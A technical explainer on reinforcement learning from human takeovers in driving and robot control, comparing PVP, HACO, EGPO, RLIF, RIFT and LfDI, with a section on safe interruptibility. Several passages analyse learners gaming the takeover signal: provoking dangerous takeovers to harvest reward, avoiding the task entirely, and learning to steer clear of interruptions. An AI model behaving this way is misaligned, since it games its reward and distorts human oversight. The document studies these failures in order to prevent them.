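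Adding the simulator's reward lowered success from 86% to 76% in MetaDrive and from 73% to 47% in CARLA. This is useful for a builder who cannot write a good reward, but leaving the reward out also changes what the learner can achieve. The JetRacer became faster than its baseline because its reward favoured speed, whereas PVP has no reward to train it to outperform the driver.

PVP's learner also chooses one definite action in each state instead of sampling from a distribution. Its human supervisors found random variation tiring because they could not easily tell when the car was about to leave the road. A version of PVP with a random policy completed only 20% of test attempts in CARLA, and the human had to drive for 12,300 of its 24,000 training steps, compared with 6,600 for the normal version. The null version of JIRL does not need a random policy to decide who drives, so a builder could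 execute the policy's average action while a person is supervising, though this would reduce exploration.

### HACO's results and later improvements

PVP grew out of Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) introduced in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. At takeover steps, HACO minimises

Q(s,a_rl) − Q(s,a_b)

It also uses temporal-difference learning without a task reward, plus a bonus for randomness. A second critic estimates the cost of future takeovers, which the policy is trained to keep low. The cost at the first step of each takeover is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the human's action and the policy's. This cost depends on the direction of the combined steering and acceleration command but not on its size, so braking much too gently can have zero cost.

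In the main experiment, a person used a steering wheel and pedals to supervise a simulated car for about 50 minutes. The car had to get past traffic, cones and other obstacles to reach its destination. The human drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or just under 28%. About 30 safety violations occurred during training, with each collision counted as one. The trained policy reached its destination in 83% of attempts on 50 scenes not used in training.

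Soft actor-critic reached a similar 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,770 violations, roughly 90 times as many as HACO. Most of this difference came from HACO's faster learning, since HACO had about 1.0 violations per thousand steps and soft actor-critic about 2.8. IWR, in a single run with the same kind of human supervision, reached 64% and had more than four times as many collisions per test attempt as HACO.

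PVP's main improvement is that it limits the values. HACO's takeover loss can always fall further if the critic widens the gap between the two actions, so extreme human actions can acquire extreme values. Peng and colleagues compared the two methods with different control devices, training each for 40,000 steps:

| Device | HACO success | HACO steps driven by human | PVP success | PVP steps driven by human |
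|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 36% | 53% | 81% | 26% |
| Keyboard | 14% | 48% | 86% | 37% |
| Gamepad | 0% | 71% | 92% | 19% |

HACO did worst with a gamepad, and Peng and colleagues say this is because people tend to push the stick all the way to one side. A steering wheel produces fewer extreme values.

The size of PVP's advantage is less certain than it appears from the table. Li, Peng and Zhou originally reported 83% for HACO with a wheel, slightly better than PVP's 81%. All three also worked on the PVP paper, so HACO's much lower result in the later comparison is unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the method. Differences between human supervisors or between training runs may matter a great deal. The evidence that PVP demands less of the human is somewhat stronger, since it needed fewer human steps with every device.

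*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, whose robot trials came up earlier, adds an imitation loss to PVP. During a takeover, the policy learns from the critic's values and also directly from the human's action:

−Q(s, π(s)) − log π(a_b | s)

The second term keeps the policy near the human's behaviour even when the critic is still inaccurate. When the human does not take over, the system records an empty human action, like JIRL's Null, and omits this term.

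In MetaDrive, with eight runs per method, this version completed more of the task than HACO or EIL and needed less expert help. Compared with PVP, it was reported only to reduce expert help. The expert was a trained policy that reached its destination about 80% of the time. It took over whenever the learner's action was sufficiently unlikely under its own policy, so it checked every step without human fatigue or distraction. Using this expert makes the comparison between methods fairer than using different humans would, but less realistic.

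*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps HACO's approach to takeovers and adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. Takeovers tend to miss this problem because a car that brakes suddenly may seem safe to its own driver while forcing everyone behind it to brake too. A builder could add similar penalties for other faults that a driver notices but does not consider worth a takeover, provided the car can measure them.

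### When the human is wrong

All of these methods treat the human's actions as examples to follow. They differ more in what they assume about the controller's own driving.

| Method | Assumption about the human | Assumption about steps without a takeover | Likely result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Every takeover action is worth copying | None, because it discards them | Abrupt corrections and weaving |
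| IWR | Takeover actions are the most useful examples | They are good enough to copy, even just before a takeover | The learner keeps faults the human tolerated or missed |
| EIL | The human's action is better than every alternative | They are acceptable, except for the last 15 before a takeover | Missed mistakes become acceptable, and an unnecessary takeover makes good steps bad |
| HACO | The human's action is always better than the learner's | Later states determine their value | Extreme or overcautious driving |
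| PVP | The human's action is desirable and the learner's is not | Later states determine their value | The learner copies poor corrections and avoids harmless actions |

Even good takeovers can mislead a learner. In HACO, people usually rescued the car by slowing it down, so the learner also drove slowly and often gave way at junctions when it did not need to. Slowing down was correct during the rescues, but the data contained too little confident driving for the learner to tell when it was unnecessary. Balanced batches could make this worse, because they give the rescues more weight.

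A builder can reduce the problem by recording some ordinary driving too. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two attempts themselves before letting the learner take control. In a longer trial, the driver could also take over occasionally on an easy stretch, with a flag showing that nothing was wrong. The system should then learn from the human's action without labelling the learner's action as bad.

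PVP needs a similar exception during ordinary takeovers. At step 5 of the barrier example, it labels the driver's action of −0.10 as 1 and the learner's almost identical action of −0.08 as −1. A neural network will probably give both actions a value near 0, so the learner learns less from the driver's action. The system should leave out the negative label when the two actions differ by less than a small tolerance.

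Poor human driving is harder to detect because the methods use human driving as their standard. Peng and colleagues assume that the human always demonstrates desirable actions and warn that poor demonstrations would damage learning. They support this warning with a theoretical bound but did not test it with deliberately bad drivers. They suggest that training should penalise clear failures, such as collisions, even when the human causes them. A simpler addition would be a button that lets the driver discard the last takeover, since drivers usually know when they have just oversteered.

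## Penalties for takeovers and the behaviour they encourage

A learner can copy the human's actions during a takeover, and it can also learn from the fact that the takeover happened. The builder controls the second kind of learning by choosing how to penalize takeovers. The builder can set no penalty, make takeovers the only thing penalized in training, or design the updates so that takeovers do not affect what the learner prefers. Each choice can go wrong in a way that the builder cannot detect from the takeover rate alone.

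### When takeovers cost nothing

Suppose a learner earns an average reward of 0.5 per step at busy junctions, where an expert would earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 50 if the learner drives alone and 100 if the expert drives. If the training system credits the learner with all the reward the car receives, even while the expert is driving, triggering a takeover is worth twice as much as driving alone. The surest way to trigger one is to do something dangerous. The learner can acquire this behaviour without understanding it, because training makes an action more likely whenever more reward follows it.

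Peng, Li and colleagues designed EGPO to prevent this (*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, 2021). Three of the four researchers later developed HACO. The expert in EGPO is a policy trained beforehand. At each step, the system calculates how likely the expert would be to choose the learner's proposed action. If the probability is high enough, the car executes that action, and otherwise the expert drives. For this rule to work, the system must be able to query the expert at every step. But EGPO's limit on takeovers requires only a record of who was driving, so it also works with a human safety driver.

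The team trained EGPO in MetaDrive for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and tested it without the expert on 50 new scenes. The full method reached the destination in 85% of attempts, close to the expert's 86%. When the team removed the takeover limit, the expert had to take over extremely often during training, and the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road. In testing, it never reached the destination.

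Such a complete failure is surprising, because EGPO already has some protection. During a takeover, it stores the expert's action and, like HACO, lowers the critic's value for the learner's action. One likely reason for the failure is that the expert prevents nearly all crashes, so the replay buffer contains very few of them. The critic has to estimate the value of a dangerous action from similar situations in which the expert took over and drove on safely.

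### How EGPO limits takeovers

EGPO treats training as a problem with a constraint:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ C

Here cₜ is 1 if the expert is driving at step t and 0 otherwise, and C is the maximum number of steps the expert may drive in one attempt. Peng and colleagues set C to 20, in attempts of up to 1,500 steps.

A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, turns the constraint into a price. The policy now maximises

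E[Σ γᵗ rₜ − λ(Σ γᵗ cₜ − C)]

so each step of expert driving costs it λ in reward. As in HACO, a second critic estimates the future cost of takeovers, here the number of such steps.

The right takeover penalty, λ, is hard to know in advance, so the system adjusts it during training. The standard method raises λ a little after each round in which takeovers exceed the limit and lowers it after each round in which they fall below it. Because λ depends on the accumulated excess, it keeps rising until takeovers fall below the limit and stays high long afterwards, which makes the learner too cautious. Eventually λ drops too far, and takeovers exceed the limit again.

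EGPO uses a PID controller instead, a standard engineering tool that also keeps a room at a set temperature or a car at a set speed. It combines the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change:

λ = K_p δ + K_i Σδ + K_d Δδ

where δ is the average number of expert steps per attempt minus C, Σδ is its sum over all rounds so far, and Δδ is the change since the last round. The three constants were 5, 0.01 and 0.1. With some invented takeover counts, the price would develop like this:

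| Round | Expert steps per attempt | Excess (δ) | Accumulated excess | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 200.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 149.7 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 | 72 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 18 | −2 | 70 | 0 |

The formula gives −9.7 in round 4, but λ cannot go below zero. A penalty based only on the accumulated excess would still be near its peak in that round, even though the learner is already under the limit. Without the PID controller, training was highly unstable and the success rate fell from 85% to 67%.

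A learner is not penalised for takeovers while it stays below the limit C, so it could use its 20 steps at the same difficult junction on every attempt. A builder should therefore lower C as training goes on. With a human, counting takeovers would also be fairer than counting their steps, because the driver chooses how long to hold the wheel. At ten steps per second, a single two-second takeover uses all 20 steps.

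In a small trial with a person at a steering wheel, EGPO reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, with about 6 collisions during training. Without a human, soft actor-critic with a limit on collisions took 185,000 steps to reach 94% and had about 450 collisions. The person chose when to take over, so the system did not need to know how likely they were to choose the learner's action. The trial used a single map, so it does not show how well the result would carry over to new roads.

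EGPO also reached a success rate of 79% without any task reward, so takeovers contain a lot of information about how to drive. However, this version still learned from the expert's actions, so the result does not show that a penalty for takeovers alone would be enough.

### When takeovers are the only cost

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) relies much more heavily on the penalty. It gives a reward of −1 to the learner's last action before a takeover and 0 to every other action, with no task reward. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then trains the learner on these rewards.

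The argument for penalising takeovers is that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, whereas one that tries to avoid takeovers learns to stay out of the situation and can become a better driver than the human who supervised it.

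In the earlier barrier example, RLIF would give the learner's action at step 3, just before the takeover, a reward of −1. If no more takeovers follow and the learner would make the same choices again, the critic's values for steps 1, 2 and 3 settle at about −0.98, −0.99 and −1. The null version of JIRL, by contrast, gave all three actions full reward.

As printed, the algorithm penalises the previous action at every step where the expert intervenes. In a five-step takeover, it would therefore penalise one action by the learner and four by the expert. Applying the penalty only when a takeover starts avoids penalising the expert's actions.

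RLIF needs takeovers to be more likely when the learner's action is worse, but it doesn't need the human to drive well. Luo and colleagues modelled this with a simulated expert that judges actions using one policy and drives using another, which can be much worse. If the learner's action is worse than the expert's by more than a set amount, the expert takes over with a high probability, such as 95%. Across several simulated tasks, RLIF scored on average two to three times as high as the best version of DAgger, and the difference was larger when the expert drove badly. The team also trained a real robot arm on an insertion task, with a person making the corrections.

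The penalty doesn't measure whether the learner completes its task. A car that stays parked causes no takeovers and receives a perfect score of 0.

### Why avoiding takeovers does not define a task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain when this matters. They describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action:

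d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discount gives early steps more weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If the learner may use any policy, including random ones, the achievable sets of frequencies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided solid like a cube but usually in many more dimensions.

If φ(s,a) is the probability that the human takes over after action a in state s, then the policy's takeover rate is

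I(d) = Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a)

This is a linear function of the frequencies. A linear function on a polytope always has its minimum on a *face*, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side, just as a cube can touch a table with any of these. The policies with the fewest takeovers therefore form a face. If some policies avoid takeovers completely, they make up this face.

For example, a spacecraft above its landing site, simplified to one state, can descend gently, hover or descend too fast. The frequencies of these actions add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner. If the human takes over only when the craft descends too fast, the takeover-free policies form the edge between descending gently and hovering, so hovering forever avoids takeovers as well as descending gently does. If the human also takes over when the craft hovers, only the corner for descending gently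 is left.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the human is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. If descending gently earns 1 and hovering earns 0, the difference is 1 for the human who tolerates hovering and 0 for the one who does not. If the human takes over whenever the learner departs from the best policy, the face is a single point. If the human reacts only to one bad action in one state, the face is very large and includes many policies that never do anything useful.

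An action can also be off the face even if the human would not respond to it directly, because it leads to a state where a takeover is unavoidable, as when a car drifts towards a barrier.

In a test of the theory on the standard lunar lander simulation, the simulated human intervened only if the craft descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The results also varied a lot between training runs, as expected if many policies avoid takeovers equally well. In another simulation, a running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and made slow progress.

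A safety driver on a public road is probably more like the tolerant human in these examples than the strict one. Safety drivers take over to prevent collisions, but they often tolerate a car that is slow or hesitates at a junction. As the learner gets better at avoiding danger, the drivers' takeovers provide less information about the rest of its driving.

### Keeping the learner near a useful policy

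To choose between policies on the face, Pronovost and colleagues add a *prior policy*, π₀, which usually comes from imitating demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ,aₜ) − ω KL[π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)])]

The KL divergence measures how far the learner's distribution over actions is from the prior's, and is 0 when the two are identical. The constant ω sets how heavily a departure from the prior is penalized. The system never needs the value of φ, because it records −1 when a takeover happens and 0 otherwise, which gives the right average.

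In the one-state landing example, suppose the prior usually descends too fast and the human takes over every time it does. The methods then give these policies:

| Policy | Descend gently | Hover | Descend too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| RLIF | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| RIFT, very small ω | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |

RLIF uses an algorithm that rewards randomness, so it chooses the two safe actions equally often. RIFT keeps the prior's preference for descending gently over hovering, but if ω is too large, it also keeps much of the prior's dangerous behaviour. In the experiments, performance stayed close to the best across one or two orders of magnitude of ω, so ω does not need very careful tuning.

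In one lunar lander test, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of attempts and RLIF in 62%. When takeovers came 64 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 2%. RIFT also succeeded 95% of the time when the simulated human missed 99% of the steps where a takeover was needed. It was more sensitive to unnecessary takeovers than to late or missed ones, because each unnecessary takeover ended the attempt and left no record of what would have happened next. When these were so frequent that 99% of otherwise successful attempts would have had one, RIFT succeeded 61% of the time, about the same as RLIF.

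The learner could go beyond what the prior did. When the takeover rule also excluded the speeds at which the expert normally landed, RIFT learned to approach more slowly. If a landing failed, it sometimes circled back and tried again, which neither the expert nor the prior had done.

But RIFT depends on a prior that contains information about the task. If the prior chooses all actions with equal probability, RIFT becomes the same as RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues built a prior by training a policy only to avoid takeovers. It landed in nearly half of its attempts, and further training with RIFT barely changed that because the prior contained the same information as the takeovers. A policy cloned from a safety driver should be much more useful as a prior, although RIFT will tend to preserve any faults in that policy that the driver tolerates.

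The experiments used an optimal policy or a simple rule in place of a human, and it could only stop the attempt, not show the learner what to do. Training in the lunar lander took 2.5 million steps, which at ten steps per second would be almost 70 hours of supervision. The results are good evidence that avoiding takeovers is not enough to define a task, but weaker evidence that RIFT would work with a tired driver and a few hours of road time.

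### Combining a penalty with a task reward

A builder who can write a reasonable task reward can take the simpler option of subtracting a penalty for takeovers from it. A parked car then no longer gets the best score, but the size of the penalty matters.

Suppose a learner earns 30 more reward by turning across traffic at a junction than by taking a detour, and one turn in five leads to a takeover. If the penalty for each takeover is 100, the average penalty per turn is 20, so the turn is still worthwhile. If the penalty is above 150, the learner does better to take the detour. It then gets no more practice at the turn, so the risk of a takeover there never falls. Kendall and colleagues worried about this effect. EGPO reduces the problem by adjusting the penalty, which falls once takeovers are under the limit.

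Ending the attempt when a takeover happens can penalise the controller much more than the builder intended, as with the terminal records described earlier. Suppose the next state is worth 50, the discount is 0.99 and the takeover penalty is 1. Ignoring any task reward for that step, the critic's target for the last action is −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5 if the attempt continues, but −1 if it ends.

In one test, Pronovost and colleagues set the takeover penalty to zero, which should have kept the policy close to the prior. When takeovers counted as final states, the learner still moved away from the prior to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend *truncation*, where the car may stop and restart but the critic still includes the value of the next state. JIRL's fixed penalty of −1 is mild for a similar reason: the attempt continues after the baseline takes control.

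If future rewards are mostly negative, ending the attempt has the opposite effect. Under RLIF, a learner that expects three more takeovers faces a total reward of about −3. If the first takeover ended the attempt, the total would be only −1, so an early takeover would be better. Truncation avoids both problems. A builder should keep true final states for real crashes and tasks that have really ended.

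### When the learner should ignore takeovers

Some takeovers have nothing to do with how well the learner is driving. The driver may need to let an ambulance pass, or the test track may be about to close. A penalty in these cases teaches the learner to avoid places where it did nothing wrong.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, the human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outside is worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

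A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated takeovers, it eventually prefers the actions that would be best if no takeover happened again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the aim as learning how the environment behaves without learning the pattern of interruptions. Whether an algorithm achieves this depends on which action it uses in its updates.

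*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis beyond takeovers. In an ordinary control problem, the machine executes the action the policy chooses. The paper's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. This function can describe a human takeover, a safety filter or a worn steering motor.

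### One update under each rule

Q-learning, one of the oldest off-policy algorithms, updates its values with

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′)]

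Without takeovers, a′ is the action the learner takes next. If the human takes over, a′ could be either the action the learner chose or the one the human executed. Langlois and Everitt call the first version virtual Sarsa and the second empirical Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong's modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, also uses the learner's choice.

The following example uses the rewards from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs. At a junction, a car can take the main road for a reward of 1 or a side road for 0.9. The side road leads straight to another junction of the same kind. On the main road, the car first has to choose between keeping going, for a reward of 1, and stopping, for a reward of 0. Either choice then leads to the next junction. With a discount of 0.5 and no takeovers, the correct values are:

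- main road at the junction: 2
- side road at the junction: 1.9
- keep going on the main road: 2
- stop on the main road: 1

The critic has already learned these values. The learner now takes the main road and chooses to keep going, but the driver takes over and stops to let an ambulance pass. With a learning rate of 0.5, each rule updates the value of taking the main road as follows:

| Rule | Next action in the update | Target | New value of the main road |
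|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, keep going | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa with the chosen action | The learner's choice, keep going | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa with the executed action | The driver's action, stop | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Under the last rule, a single ambulance lowers the main road's value to 1.75, below the side road's 1.9. With a smaller learning rate, this would take several takeovers. In the long run, this learner settles on the side road if the driver stops the car on more than 30% of its trips along the main road. The other two rules keep the main road's value at 2 however often the driver intervenes.

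Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Langlois and Everitt proved similar results for their wider class of modifications. Sarsa with the executed action does not always have a stable solution, but if one exists, the algorithm converges to values that take future takeovers into account.

Langlois and Everitt show that on-policy algorithms can ignore takeovers too, as Sarsa does when its update uses the chosen action. They also consider methods that try out whole policies and keep the ones with the highest total reward. These methods have no separate update for each action, and they adapt to takeovers in whatever way increases the total.

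In soft actor-critic, the critic's target uses an action from the learner's own policy, as in Sarsa with the chosen action. JIRL's real transitions therefore do not directly penalise the learner for future takeovers.

### Which action to store

The system also has to choose which action to store in the transition for the takeover step. In the ambulance example, the learner proposed to keep going, the driver stopped, and the car received 0.

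If the system stores the executed action, the target for stopping is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. If it stores the proposed action, it treats the takeover as part of the environment. It records a reward of 0 for continuing, and the target for that action is 1, when the correct value is 2. Once repeated takeovers have pushed the value of continuing down to 1, even with Q-learning, the main road's value will be only 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the learner will choose the side road.

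In this example, the driver's action earned less than the learner's would have, so the learner was wrongly discouraged. The same mistake can also wrongly encourage the learner, because when the driver rescues the car from a bad action, the system credits that action with the rescue. This is the incentive described at the start of this section. JIRL's fabricated transition creates a weaker form of it, because the reduced reward offsets only part of the error.

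Storing the proposed action can be right when a fault in the machine modifies it. Langlois and Everitt used a small grid world in which a robot could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The robot drank it when trained with Q-learning or with Sarsa using the chosen action, because both algorithms valued the later states as if the robot could still move as intended. If the system had recorded the intended moves, these algorithms would have learned to avoid the whisky. A builder should therefore store the driver's action during a takeover, but the commanded angle when a worn steering motor fails to follow it.

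### What the proofs require

Both sets of proofs assume a finite number of states and a separate stored value for each state and action. They also require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong keep the probability of a takeover below 1, although it may rise towards 1 over time.

This is a serious limitation for a car. If a safety driver always prevents the learner from hitting a barrier, the learner never experiences the crash, and the update rule cannot supply the missing information. To satisfy the condition, the driver would sometimes have to let the car crash.

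A learner that ignores all takeovers would also lose the most useful information a safety driver provides. Separating takeovers by cause makes more sense. The flag suggested earlier for voluntary takeovers on easy stretches could also mark those unrelated to the learner's driving, and training would then leave out the penalty too. All other takeovers would count towards a limit like EGPO's, alongside a task reward. For both kinds of takeover, the system would store the executed action and include the value of the next state.

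| Choice | What it encourages | Warning sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers cost nothing | Relying on the human in difficult places | High reward in training but low success when tested without takeovers | Limit takeovers and adjust the price during training |
| Takeovers are the only cost | Avoiding the task | Takeovers fall together with speed, distance or completed trips | Add a task reward, or keep the learner near a prior that can do the task |
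| A large penalty on top of a task reward | Avoiding difficult manoeuvres | Some turns or junctions disappear from the learner's driving | Lower the penalty and set routes that include those manoeuvres |
| A takeover counts as a final state | Avoiding takeovers at almost any cost, or seeking an early one if future rewards are negative | Behaviour changes even with the takeover penalty set to zero | Use truncation, and keep final states for real endings |
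| The learner ignores all takeovers | Repeating mistakes that the human always corrects | The same takeover keeps happening in the same place | Ignore only the takeovers that the driver marks as unrelated |
| The system stores the proposed action with the human's result | Avoiding harmless actions or repeating dangerous ones | The stored action differs from the command the machine received | Store the executed action, and keep the proposed one in a separate field |

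## Late, missed and inconsistent takeovers

Most of the methods so far treat the start of a takeover as the moment of the mistake. A real driver usually takes over some time after the mistake, and sometimes not at all. The delay varies between drivers and from one takeover to the next.

### From noticing to steering

A driver has to notice a problem, decide to act and then move the wheel or the pedals. Sun, Wang and colleagues built a computer model of a driver around these stages in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026). The simulated driver misjudges distances slightly, gives extra weight to anything approaching fast, and moves the controls only after a delay.

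A safety driver can take longer to decide whether to intervene than to move the controls, because waiting is sometimes the right choice. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) saw this in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, when they asked people to supervise a simulated car. Some people reacted too slowly. Others saw a mistake developing and may have waited to see whether the car would recover. Some supervisors took control too late to prevent a crash.

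The delay for a driver already watching begins when the mistake becomes visible, a moment the log does not record. If an alert calls the driver back, the delay begins with the alert, and the driver then has to work out what is happening on the road. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that readiness has several parts that develop at different speeds. A driver may have looked up but not yet understood the situation, or decided to step in before being able to steer safely.

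Published takeover times come mainly from drivers who were doing something else. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a device or looking at another task, and less time when the situation was urgent. At 54 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 40 metres in 2.7 seconds, so a request for help needs the time limit and default action described earlier.

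These takeover times usually end at the driver's first movement of the controls, when the driver may not yet have the car under control. Sun and colleagues cite a study that tried to predict whether drivers would control the car well or badly in the first three seconds. The predictions had an F1 score of only 64%, where 100% is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

The 2.7 seconds is a poor estimate for a safety driver and could be too high or too low. A watching driver already knows the scene and may have both hands near the wheel. But that driver gets no alarm, and a slow drift can go on for several seconds before it looks like a fault. A team could measure the delay for its own drivers by adding small steering errors at random moments on a closed track.

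### What a delay does to the data

If the driver takes over 1.5 seconds after a mistake, a car moving at 15 metres per second has already travelled 22.5 metres, and a system running at ten steps per second has stored 15 bad steps.

As in the earlier barrier example, the null version of JIRL gives these steps their full reward, IWR copies them, and RLIF directly penalises only the last one. A method that treats a Null as approval records all 15 steps as good driving.

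If a driver takes over 200 times for 20 steps each, the team collects 4,000 steps of correction. If each takeover comes 15 steps late, the team also collects 3,000 steps of the mistakes that made the corrections necessary.

A late takeover also gives a less useful correction, as with the driver who brakes just before a collision. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated humanoid robot. They used a program in place of the human because people could not control the robot. With data sets of equal size, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when takeovers came early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 when they came late, about 20% lower than with early takeovers.

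RIFT tolerated stops that came 64 steps late, but it had a useful prior policy to fall back on and did not learn from the human's actions.

### How far back to relabel

The obvious repair is EIL's rule, which marks the steps just before each takeover as bad. Suppose the learner starts to drift at step 100 and the driver takes over at step 115. The result depends on how many steps the system relabels:

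| Steps relabelled | Bad steps still marked good | Good steps marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 15 |

EIL's own window of 15 steps is exactly right here. A window of 30 would wrongly mark 15 extra steps as bad before each takeover, or 30,000 steps over 2,000 takeovers. These steps would cluster at bends and junctions, because takeovers do. Many would show the car approaching a junction correctly, so the learner would be taught to avoid correct approaches.

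No single window length works if the delay varies. Zhu and colleagues tried EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. It performed poorly when they marked all 30 steps as bad, and also when they marked every step outside the window of bad steps as good. They eventually counted a step as good only if it lay outside the 30-step window. Even then, on a simulated highway, every attempt by the trained policy ended with a collision or the car leaving the road. The policy also drove faster than those from the competing methods, which suggests that it had learned to treat risky driving as acceptable.

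A builder who wants simple labels can leave a gap of unlabeled steps between the good ones and the bad ones. If drivers react after 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and the controller takes 10 steps per second, the last five steps before a takeover are almost certainly bad, and anything more than 25 steps before it is probably good. The 20 steps in between can stay in the replay buffer without a label.

### Comparing stretches of driving

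Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), avoids deciding which individual steps were bad. It compares whole stretches of driving, and it asks the human afterwards to rate how far things had gone when they took over:

1. The car had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It had made a serious mistake, for example one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
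3. It was in a critical state, and only immediate action could save the attempt.
4. It had already crashed, or the human could no longer prevent the attempt from ending.

The method assumes that every step has a hidden cost and that the human takes over once the total for the recent stretch exceeds a tolerance, α. An attentive human has a low α and a distracted one a high α. Now take a stretch A that led to a takeover and a stretch B that did not. If the human was at least as tolerant during A as during B, then

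cost(A) > α_A ≥ α_B ≥ cost(B)

so A must have been worse. If the human was more tolerant during B, the method makes no comparison, because a distracted person might have let something worse go by.

A neural network learns the cost of each step from many such pairs. It adds up the costs in each stretch, giving totals C_A and C_B, and estimates the probability that A was worse:

P = exp(C_A) / (exp(C_A) + exp(C_B))

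With totals of 2 and 1, P is 0.73, and training would widen the gap. The comparisons can show which steps were at fault because ordinary driving appears in both kinds of stretch. If steady driving followed by a drift leads to takeovers, and steady driving alone does not, only the drift needs a high cost.

The network also trains on the human's actions with random noise added, and learns to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Without this step, which keeps the costs realistic, 99% of the highway attempts ended early. The policy then learns to imitate the human's actions during takeovers and to keep the predicted cost low the rest of the time.

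Real people supervised the training on three simulated road tasks, although the paper does not report how many people took part. On the highway, the LfDI policy travelled 928 units on average and 34% of its attempts ended early, compared with 510 units and 85% for HG-DAgger. At a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of its attempts and HG-DAgger completed 61%. At an intersection, each method completed about half of its attempts, but LfDI crashed or left the road slightly less often. The highway result required a lot of supervision, with more than 2,200 takeovers.

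When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human's ratings with a rough guess at the human's tolerance, the share of highway attempts that ended early rose from 34% to 58%.

LfDI also learned from attempts that nobody supervised by rating every crash as a 4. Without this extra data, 50% of attempts ended early. Nobody would let a real car crash to collect such examples, but a team can search its logs for hard braking or lane crossings that the driver missed and rate them as missed takeovers.

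A weakness of the rating scale is that it mixes the driver's delay with the danger of the situation. If a child runs into the road and the driver brakes at once, the takeover still rates a 3. The inequality also fails if the driver was looking at a phone during stretch B, because the absence of a takeover is then no evidence of B's cost. A builder should compare only stretches when the driver was watching.

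### Takeovers after stalled progress

To save human time, researchers often test their methods with simulated humans, many of which take over when a single action is bad enough. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked whether real people behave this way by having eight people each supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They controlled about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps.

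For each task, the team trained a reference policy and its value function V*(s), which shows roughly how close the robot is to success in state s. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Takeovers were better explained by recent progress:

V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ)

This is the change in value over the last k steps. If the value goes 0.50, 0.60, 0.61, 0.60, 0.60, no single action looks terrible, but the robot has stopped making progress. People tended to step in at that point.

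Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated human on this rule and tested it on held-out recordings. It flagged 61% of the steps with a takeover, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged had one. A model based on single bad actions flagged 45% of the steps with a takeover, and 11% of the steps it flagged had one. Progress therefore predicts takeovers better than single bad actions do, but it leaves most of people's timing unexplained.

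It is also unclear how far the finding applies to cars. The participants were instructed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain the result. A robot arm can also try again after fumbling an object, whereas one bad steering action beside a barrier may make a driver grab the wheel.

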